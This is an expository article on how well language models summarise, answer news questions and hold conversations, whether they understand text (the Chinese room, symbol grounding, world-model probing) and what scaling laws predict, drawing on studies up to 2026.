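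This seems to reverse the 2023 result, even though the models are far better. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier studies asked for overall preferences, which favour fluent prose. This can't be the whole explanation, because their own raters also preferred the human summaries overall. Some of the difference is probably because the material was harder than short news articles.

### Broader conclusions than the paper's

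A summary can get every number right and still overstate a result. For example, "the therapy helps patients" is a broader claim than a trial's report that the therapy helped most of its patients. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for three such changes in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. The changes were dropping a quantity, moving a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

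Peters and Chin-Yee found a generalised conclusion in 20 of 100 medical abstracts. When models summarised the same abstracts, 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contained one, as did 46 of DeepSeek's, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 89 of Llama 3.3 70B's. Asking for accuracy often increased the number, to 80 for ChatGPT-4o and 87 for DeepSeek, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 24. They also compared models' summaries of full medical articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which experts write for doctors. The odds that a summary contained a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts.

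Some of these changes are harmless. Few readers would be misled by "reduces" in place of "reduced", and expert summaries for doctors are a demanding comparison. But the differences between models are too large to dismiss, and size doesn't explain them. Llama 2 70B produced generalised conclusions for 51 of the medical abstracts, while Llama 3.3 70B, a newer model with the same number of parameters, did so for 89. The increase must come from something Meta changed in training.

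A later study, *Generics in science communication* (2026), suggests one cause. It reports that language models rated unqualified scientific statements higher than both laypeople and scientists did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred such statements for reporting science, whereas the human respondents clearly did not. A model that prefers the broad version of a claim will tend to write that version.

### Answers about the news

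According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), 10% of respondents to the Reuters Institute's latest survey get news from AI chatbots. A chatbot that answers a question about the news has to find relevant articles and then summarise them, and it can fail at either step.

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC ran the largest international test, published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and their journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the 2,709 answers they rated. Sourcing problems were the most common (31% of answers), followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of any other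 assistant, mostly because of its sourcing. For example, when Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical radio segment as if it were news and linked to an unrelated video.

The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), puts the misrepresentation rate at 45%, which is too broad because it includes answers whose only significant fault was a missing source. Among the answers in the BBC's part of the study, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%.

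Chatbots now have more trouble finding short news articles than reading them. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Suzgun, Shen and colleagues gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions in February 2026, in six languages, about BBC stories published the same day. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right. In a one-day check without answer options, scores were about 16 points lower. More than 70% of the errors occurred because the chatbot found no useful source or found a different one with different details. For example, a BBC article in Hindi said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but models answered from English pages that gave 10% to 12%. Chatbots found the right source but misread it in only 49 of the 12,600 answers.

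Longer answers give a model more chances to be wrong. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, gave four models with web search 3,135 questions about politics and checked every factual claim in the answers:

| Model (May 2026) | Claims per answer | False claims | Answers with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.9 | 0.85% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 3.07% | 24.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 4.30% | 41.1% |
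| Grok 4.3 | 19.0 | 3.62% | 42.9% |

The ranking is less reliable than it looks, because the automatic checker used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and models often favour text like their own. The checker also rejected some claims that experts accepted. The experts agreed with each other only moderately, scoring 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They often disagreed about how strictly to read a phrase like "most states".

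None of these three studies compares chatbots with what people would otherwise use, but *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard that did. The test used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots.

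### Very long documents

The simplest way to test how well a model uses a long text is to hide one sentence in it and ask the model about that sentence. Many models pass easily, partly because the question and the sentence share words. Ali Modarressi and colleagues removed this clue in their 2025 test, NoLiMa. For example, a model might have to work out which character has been to Dresden from a sentence about someone living next to the Semper Opera House, which is in Dresden. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts and 69.7% on texts of 32,000 tokens.

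Whole novels are harder still. In 2024, Marzena Karpinska and colleagues asked people who had read recently published novels to write pairs of claims about them, one true and one false. GPT-4o judged both claims correctly for 55.8% of the pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. Many of the claims depended on the whole story, so finding a single passage wasn't enough to judge them.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) included a task in which a model summarises about 20 documents, tens of thousands of tokens in total, and cites the right document for each point. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 13 models that attempted it, scoring 31 out of 100 on a measure that combines coverage and citation.

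All these models are at least a generation old. The study by Liu and colleagues is more recent and uses five datasets, including one of very long documents. When they commissioned new human summaries, which no model could have seen in training, the human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew on every dataset, including the one with very long documents.

### How a text predictor holds a conversation

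A chatbot uses the same text prediction for conversation as for other tasks. Software joins all the messages so far into one text, marking where each message begins and who sent it, then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model predicts what comes next until it produces an end marker. For the next reply, the input is the same text plus the reply just given and the user's new message. If someone asks about the weather in Oslo in July and then types "and in winter?", the model can connect the two questions because both are in its context window.

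Post-training teaches the model what to write after the marker that begins the assistant's turn. *A Survey of LLM Alignment* (2025) describes two main approaches for long conversations. Developers either train the model on example dialogues in which a good reply depends on earlier messages, or use reinforcement learning over several turns. This training teaches the model to treat a short, vague message as a request with a purpose.

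Training on people's preferences can also lead a model to guess what a user needs instead of asking. When raters compare single replies, they will often prefer a complete answer to a clarifying question, even if the question would lead to a better result a few messages later.

### Passing for a person

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed judging machines by whether they could pass for a person in written conversation. Jones and Bergen tested this in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge chatted by text with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was which. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games, more often than they picked the real person. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 56% of its games, and ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, in 23%.

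In the Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but only when its prompt told it to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. Without a persona, GPT-4.5 got 36% and GPT-4o got 21%, which was no better than ELIZA. GPT-4.5 had the same weights with and without the persona, so the difference came from style. Post-training gives assistants a polite, thorough manner that is easy to recognise, and a prompt can remove it.

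*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) repeated the test in Finnish, where the investigators had expected imitation to be harder. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 and undecided 3. The model met the investigators' preset criterion for passing, but 36 games are too few to rule out that judges are right about twice as often as they are wrong.

Five minutes of small talk doesn't require much interpretation. People who use a model for work give it complicated instructions, correct them and then check whether the result follows the corrections, but a judge rarely does this.

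### The same task in pieces

Laban and colleagues tested this with 600 tasks, such as writing a short program, querying a database or solving a word problem. They gave each task to a model either all at once or in pieces, with another model playing the user and revealing at most one piece per message. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. The answer seems to be 3 hours until the last piece, which is that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes. Since eight melt each hour, Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs 5 hours.

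Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance fell by an average of 39% when the information came in pieces over several messages. GPT-4.1's score on database queries dropped from 93 to 46. Models that received all the pieces in one message, as a list, kept 95% of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces was not the problem.

The models could still often solve the tasks, but not reliably. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times per condition and compared good runs (the 90th percentile) with bad ones (the 10th). Scores in good runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Models tended to answer too early, make assumptions about missing details and then build on their own wrong answers. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote longer replies but did no better than the others.

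A user who noticed the problem might restate everything in a final message. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's average score from 59 to 77, compared with 93 when it got everything at the start. The final message contained all the necessary information, so the earlier exchange must have lowered the score, probably because the wrong attempts were still in the context.

### Size, training and what is left

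In these experiments, larger models did better when the instructions merely came as a list. Three of the smaller ones lost 8% to 14% of their performance, while the strongest lost almost nothing. But size did not help with instructions spread over several messages. Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5% of its performance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far more capable model, kept 64.5%.

Training has done more to help models handle tasks that arrive over several messages. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, used a model as its own teacher. One copy gets the whole task in a single message, a second gets it in pieces, and training makes the second behave more like the first. When given tasks in pieces, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. According to Chen and colleagues, no stronger teacher was available because even the leading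 models still do worse when a task arrives in pieces.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to misunderstanding between user and model rather than a lack of ability. The success of Chen and colleagues' method fits this view, since a model can hardly teach itself an ability it lacks. The restating experiment fits it less well, because GPT-4o remained 16 points short even after the user made the whole request explicit.

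Instruction tuning may matter less for summarisation now than it did for earlier models. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) compared 19 small models and found that most performed about the same before and after instruction tuning. The best, including one with 3 billion parameters, matched models with 70 billion. Newer pretraining data may already contain enough requests and answers to teach models the format.

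These results count against the strict claim that scale alone is enough, since changes in training fixed a failure that larger models still had. They are less of a problem for the view that pretraining supplies the abilities and later training only brings them out. GPT-3's good summaries after five examples support that view, as does a model learning from its own single-message answers.

Some failures have persisted despite both kinds of improvement. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reports asking leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but some presented old figures as current or applied the rules of one part of the United Kingdom to all of it. Suzgun and colleagues also changed a detail in some of their news questions so that they assumed something false, as a user who misremembered the news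 might. Models that had answered 88% to 96% of the normal questions correctly answered 19% to 70% of the altered ones correctly, and the most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

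## Does a model that predicts text understand it?

Asking whether a language model understands a document may mean one of three things. The question may be about behaviour, such as whether the model can summarise the document and answer questions about it. It may be about whether the model has an internal model, a representation of what the document describes that it uses to work out its answers. Or it may be about reference, which concerns whether the word "bear" in the model's output is about bears, as it is when a hiker shouts it, and whether anything like experience goes with the word. The best-known arguments against understanding in machines concern reference, while most of the experiments test for internal models, so even a completely successful experiment can leave those arguments unanswered.

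### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle published the Chinese room argument in 1980, in "Minds, Brains, and Programs". He was responding to programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. A good program can be asked whether the man ate the hamburger and will answer no, although the story doesn't say so.

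Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined doing a program's job by hand. He sits in a locked room with sheets of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in a story and some questions, all in Chinese. He matches the shapes against the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes and passes them back. Even if the rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, yet he has done everything a computer running the program would do. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

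The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and the notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply think his head would then contain two sets of knowledge cut off from each other. The disagreement rests mostly on intuition, which is a poor guide to a rulebook as large as a language model. Producing one token with Llama 3.1 405B requires roughly 800 billion arithmetic operations, which would take a person about 25,000 years at one operation a second.

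Others suggested putting the program in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle replied that the camera's signals would reach the man in the room as more symbols. His argument therefore applies to every computer program, not only those that learn from text, because he thought that understanding depends on biological powers of the brain that a program lacks. Searle assumed that the program behaves perfectly, so his argument doesn't rule out building a superintelligent program, even though such a program would understand nothing if he was right.

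### Words that lead only to other words

In "The Symbol Grounding Problem" (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition consists of more Chinese characters. A person who already speaks another language might eventually manage it, much as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts. Harnad argued that someone with no first language would go from one definition to the next forever without reaching a meaning.

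Harnad's solution was to connect some words directly to the senses. A system that can recognise horses and stripes by sight can learn from a description alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then recognise the first one it sees. It can therefore learn most words from other words, as long as it learns some through the senses. In 2016, Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues treated whole dictionaries as networks of definitions and found that about 1% of the words were enough to define all the rest.

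The outlook for current chatbots is better than Harnad's dictionary might suggest, because most of them also train on images. If a small grounded vocabulary can support a large one, a model may not need a picture of everything it reads about. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) calls such access to the world "derivative", because the model receives ready-made image vectors and doesn't explore anything with a body. The point about image vectors is weak, since the human brain also works on signals that the eye has already processed. The point about exploration is stronger, because a child can walk round a chair, push it and sit on it, whereas a model trained on stored photographs cannot.

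### The octopus and the parrot

In "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a language model trained on form alone has no way to learn meaning, however much text it gets. They use "form" for the observable part of language, such as letters on a screen, and "meaning" for the relation between those forms and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. Training text contains only the forms, not what the speakers intended by them.

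Bender and Koller illustrated this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and connected by a telegraph cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and takes B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks how B's copy turned out, the octopus can reply convincingly with praise. Later, an angry bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and urgently asks how to make a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, and Bender and Koller thought it would fail here.

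Bender and Koller also gave the bear message to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and its continuations were useless. Current chatbots give sensible advice, because they have trained on many texts about bears, sticks and weapons, while the octopus had read only two people's messages. The octopus argument has therefore failed as a prediction about behaviour, but not as a claim about reference, since an octopus that had read the whole internet would still never have met a bear. Bender and Koller allowed that other kinds of data could supply some meaning, such as pictures, or tests that show what program code does. Many current models train on both, so the strict argument no longer applies to them.

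Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in "Meaning without reference in large language models" (2022) that meaning comes largely from a concept's role among other concepts. On this view, "postage stamp" gets its meaning from its connections with letters, payment and post offices, and "justice" has a meaning although nobody can point to it. A model could acquire such connections from text. Piantadosi and Hill concluded that determining whether a model has meanings requires examining how its internal states relate to each other, because its training data and objective can't settle the question.

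A difficulty for this view is that the relations between concepts can fail to settle what each one refers to. If a system swapped "left" and "right" everywhere, its concepts would still fit together perfectly. But a little extra information may be enough to settle it. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples of a word like "left" in a grid drawn with text characters, and it could often apply related words, such as "right", correctly in the same kind of grid. Smaller models struggled with this.

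The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, which is mostly about other risks of large models, including their energy use and the biases in their training text. The phrase describes a system that stitches together bits of language according to how they tend to combine, and leaves the reader to supply the meaning. It conflates the claim that the system's words don't refer to anything with a second claim, which an experiment can test, that the system has learned only surface statistics.

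Quattrociocchi and colleagues list seven differences between human judgement and that of current models, in grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, awareness of one's own errors, and values. They describe text generation as a random walk on a network of tokens, and argue that scale improves the estimates of each step without changing the kind of process. The description is accurate but proves less than they want, because it doesn't explain where the probabilities come from. We could also describe a person's speech as a series of words, each more or less probable after the ones before. A model's probabilities could come from a table of word combinations or from a detailed model of the world.

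### A board inside the network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested this in a very small world, the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer only on lists of moves, with an arbitrary token for each of the 60 squares a player can move to. They did not give it the rules or any sign that there was a board.

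After the model was trained on 20 million random games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, down from 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate in the test was still only 0.02%.

They then looked for the board inside the network using a probe, a small separate program trained to read some fact from a network's internal activity. The probe classified each square as empty, black or white, and was wrong for 1.7% of squares. With an untrained model, it was wrong for about 26%.

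A probe may find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also altered the model's internal representation of the board. In one case they adjusted the model's activity until the probe's output for the disc on E6 changed from white to black. When the model continued from the altered activity, its predicted moves changed to fit the new position. This worked even for positions that no series of legal moves can produce, which memorised move combinations could hardly explain.

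The first probes were nonlinear, and simpler linear ones were wrong for more than 20% of squares. The nonlinear probes might therefore have been computing part of the board state themselves instead of reading it from the model. Neel Nanda and colleagues largely removed this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They found that the model records discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, and that a linear probe can read these labels well.

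In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven kinds of language model. After training on the full set of random games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, and their internal representations of the game were very similar. Yuan and Søgaard present this as a counterexample to Harnad and to Bender and Koller, but it is hard to agree with them about reference. All the models learned from lists of moves and had no contact with a physical board, so the result shows only that they found the same structure.

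The Othello result, however, is strong evidence for internal models, at least in a world of 64 squares with fixed rules. Ordinary language models provide some evidence too. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark read the approximate latitude and longitude of places around the world from the activity of Llama 2. When researchers replaced Claude's Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento", which is also hard to reconcile with the idea that such models store only word combinations.

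### A map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) thought the usual tests were too easy. Their example is a game on a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs into any column that isn't full. A program that picks a column at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

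Researchers turned taxi journeys in Manhattan into lists of directions, each starting with an origin and a destination, and trained transformers to predict the next turn. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Nearly every turn the models predicted was legal, and a model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

The harder tests relied on the fact that a driver's options depend only on the current location and the destination, so two routes that lead to the same corner should allow the same continuations. The best model, which was trained on random wandering, treated such routes as equivalent only about half the time. Vafa and colleagues then drew the map implied by 6,400 of its routes, which had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added errors at the same rate to correct routes, the resulting map was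 far better, so occasional errors could not explain the flaws. They concluded that the models had not recovered the map of the city.

That conclusion was wrong for the model behind the published map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the model's internal activity and found a faithful map of Manhattan. They could read the taxi's location from it with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. When they edited the activity to represent a different corner, the model usually chose the correct turn from there. A separate part of the activity represents the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed it, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

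One reason the model fails is that it loses track of the taxi's location. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, and when the signal for the current intersection weakens, the pattern for another can take over. This happens mostly when the taxi has already made many turns and is still far from its destination, which is very rare in the training data. Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the correct signal, which raised the share of routes without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. On a test with frequent detours, success rose only from 63% to 72%, so losing track of the location doesn't explain every failure.

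The models trained on shortest routes gave different results. The table includes both sets of results, and its detour column shows how often a model still produced a valid route when each turn had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal one.

| Routes in the training data | Legal next turns | Valid routes with detours | Intersections readable with at least 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
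| Shortest paths | about 100% | 8% | 12.7% |
| Shortest paths with varied street lengths | about 100% | 3% | 17.1% |
| Random wandering | about 100% | 100% | 99.6% |

All three models do equally well on the first test, but only the one trained on random routes learned the map. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello, where a model trained on random games handled forced changes of plan almost perfectly, while a model trained on championship games failed immediately. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the random datasets were also much larger. The result still matters for models trained on text, because people rarely write at random. An engineer's report follows sensible steps, just as an experienced driver follows sensible routes. A model trained on such reports may learn those steps without learning much about what happens outside them.

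Language models show a milder version of the problem. Vafa and colleagues gave several of them puzzles about which of three people sits in which seat. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle. But when two different sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored 0.21 out of 1 on this test. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its score is weak evidence about current models. Still, the example shows how a system can give perfect answers without a consistent representation behind them.

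### Do text and pictures lead to the same place?

Othello and street maps have exact states, so it is easy to check a model against them. Nobody has a complete list of states for the whole world, so researchers compare models with each other instead. The idea is that text records a structured world. People write "bee" near "flower" partly because bees and flowers occur together, and they also occur together in photographs.

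In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that models trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Text and images are like two sets of shadows cast by the same objects, and a good enough model of either set would have to represent the objects themselves.

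To measure convergence, they took 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model represents most similarly. For its caption, they found the ten other captions that a language model represents most similarly. The score is the average overlap:

score = average over all pairs of (number of neighbours in common / 10)

If three of the ten pictures nearest to a given picture belong to the ten captions nearest to its caption, that picture and caption score 0.3. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this meant strong agreement with some noise or mostly disagreement.

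They also gave a mathematical reason to expect convergence. For two things a and b, pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

PMI(a, b) = ln [ P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

If bees and flowers each appear in 1% of scenes and appear together in 0.5%, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is ln(0.005 / 0.0001), or about 3.9. Some training methods teach a model to distinguish pairs that occur close together from random pairs. Under certain conditions, the similarity between such a model's vectors for two items equals the items' PMI plus a constant. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, the PMI is the same for pictures as for descriptions, so a model trained on pictures and a model trained on descriptions learn the same arrangement of vectors.

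A real picture can be described in many ways, and each description leaves out much of it. Huh and colleagues concede this, noting that words poorly capture watching a total solar eclipse and that a belief in free speech is hard to photograph. Their proof also covers a training method other than next-token prediction. The theory works well for colours, where the match between words and appearance is unusually simple. Similarities between colours in language models roughly resemble those in human perception, as do similarities calculated from which colours occur together in photographs.

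Several groups tested the hypothesis in 2026, and their results weakened it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) noticed that larger networks can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. Wider networks get higher scores on some similarity measures even for unrelated data, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. They corrected for both effects by shuffling how the data were paired and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall arrangement disappeared, but the agreement about which items are neighbours remained.

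Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that this agreement is coarse. Their vision and language models scored 0.135 with 1,024 image-caption pairs but only 0.008 with 15 million, while scores between models of the same kind stayed at or above 0.35. In a small collection, the nearest match to a car may be the only other car. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Longer captions helped, but the benefit levelled off at 100 to 250 words, so missing detail was only part of the problem. Among recent language models, higher scores on reasoning tests no longer went with closer agreement with vision models.

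Caption quality explains some of that last finding. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues tested 21 language models, including newer ones. Models with better general knowledge did agree more closely with vision models when the captions were carefully written by people (a correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.46 for Wikipedia captions). Skill at mathematics made no significant difference. The best agreement scores were a little above 0.3, against about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. Size also isn't the only way to raise such scores. Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun report in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) that a small text model with a different training objective beat language models of up to 72 billion parameters.

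A more direct test is to move a concept from one model to another. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, used the Jacobian lens, which gives each word a vector that makes a model more likely to use that word. They computed a rotation that aligns the vectors of a text-only Llama model with those of Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts images, leaving "dog" and "elephant" out of the words used to compute it. They then took the difference between Llama's vectors for these two words, rotated it, and added it to Qwen's representation of a photograph of a dog. Qwen identified the animal as an elephant. When they edited the representation of only one half of a picture with a dog in each half, Qwen identified only the dog in that half as an elephant. The method worked 92% of the time across many pairs of objects and four source models.

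Qwen had been trained on both images and text, which could account for much of the match. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with image classifiers that had never received text. The borrowed vectors still pushed the classifiers towards the right object, but only about a fifth as strongly as the classifiers' own vectors did. Even these classifiers had learned from 1,000 categories that people had chosen and labelled, and vision models trained without labels showed no such match.

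Text alone can give a model some of the structure that vision gives, mostly at the level of broad categories. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that correlation alone cannot determine what a representation is about. Suppose an internal state responds to horses and occasionally to cows on a dark night. It might represent horses and sometimes be mistaken, or it might represent "horse or cow on a dark night" and always be right. Agreement between two models doesn't settle which, because both may respond in the same way. The same objection applies to the elephant experiment, although it does show that the shared structure affects what a model does.

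### What a rose smells like

If text captures some parts of the world better than others, the gaps should be largest where people rely least on words. Qihui Xu and colleagues looked for this pattern in a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, using existing human ratings of about 4,400 words. Some ratings covered general qualities, such as how emotional a word is. Others covered how much people experience what the word names through senses such as smell and touch, or how much it involves moving parts of the body such as the hands or feet. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini for the same ratings.

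The models agreed with people best on qualities that don't depend on the body, less well on the senses and worst on movement. Models that had also trained on images came closer to people on the visual ratings, as one would expect if the images helped. Such models differ from text-only ones in other ways, so the images may not explain all of the improvement. This supports a moderate version of Harnad's view, in which a model can learn a great deal from text and the senses supply some of what text leaves out.

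It is uncertain how much of the gap more text could close. People have written a lot about roses, and Huh and colleagues think that a model trained on a single kind of data could still reach the shared representation, only less efficiently. They compare such a model to people born blind who later gain sight. These people can't immediately recognise by eye a shape they know by touch, but they quickly learn to. A text-only model might likewise need only a little experience of images to connect them with what it has already learned. Ratings like those in Xu's study could track that progress, but they can't show whether a model has any experience of a rose, because a model that had read enough could match the human answers exactly without ever having smelled one.

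## What do larger models and more text buy?

A model trained on more text would probably describe roses better, and a larger model could retain more of what it was trained on. Researchers can predict quite precisely how far a model's loss will fall with more text and parameters, but they have much more trouble predicting what the model will then be able to do.

### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Loss followed a power law in model size, with each doubling of the parameters lowering the loss by 5%, provided there was enough text and computation. Similar laws held for the amount of text and computation. The shape of the network hardly mattered, and the loss of a 6-layer network came within 3% of that of a 48-layer network of similar size. Laboratories could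 use these laws to estimate the loss of an expensive model before paying to train it.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional computation between a larger model and more text. For ten times the computation, they advised making the model 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as much text. Developers did roughly that. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

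Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that parameters and text should grow at the same rate. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, over 7 points higher than Gopher. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the new split improved performance as much as using 1.75 to 4 times the computation would have, depending on model size.

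Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement on Kaplan's learning rate schedule, which makes adjustments to the weights smaller as training goes on. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) found that the schedule made little difference. It attributed the disagreement to a warmup period at the start of training that was too long for Kaplan's small models, and to training settings that needed tuning for each model size.

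The best-known formula from the Chinchilla work predicts loss from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on finite text. The exponents α and β set how quickly these two terms shrink as the model and the text grow. Kaplan's formulas had no E, so taken literally they implied that loss would fall towards zero, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that it would have to level off before reaching zero.

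Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the first two models below take about the same amount of computation to train, and the third takes 100 times as much as Chinchilla.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Model penalty | Text penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
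| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

Gopher was trained on too little text, which raised its loss by more than its extra parameters lowered it. Going from Chinchilla to the third model lowers the loss by only 6%, but it halves the part above E, from 0.247 to 0.124. Another hundredfold increase in computation would halve that part again, lowering the loss by only half as much as the previous increase did.

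These constants are less certain than they look. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in one of Hoffmann's graphs and refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β to 0.28 added to the error. The new values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. Before rounding, they give a predicted loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.89 for the model ten times larger. The original prediction for the larger model, 1.81, is slightly below the new value of E, so on these estimates no model could reach it.

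The new constants still support the practical advice. They imply about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, whereas the constants they published imply about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the ratio is also robust to different ways of counting the models' parameters. However, the ratio minimises only the cost of training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often train a small model on far more text than the ratio suggests, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards.

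### What a small fall in loss is worth

Whether a 6% improvement justifies using a hundred times the computation depends on what the model has learned in order to achieve it.

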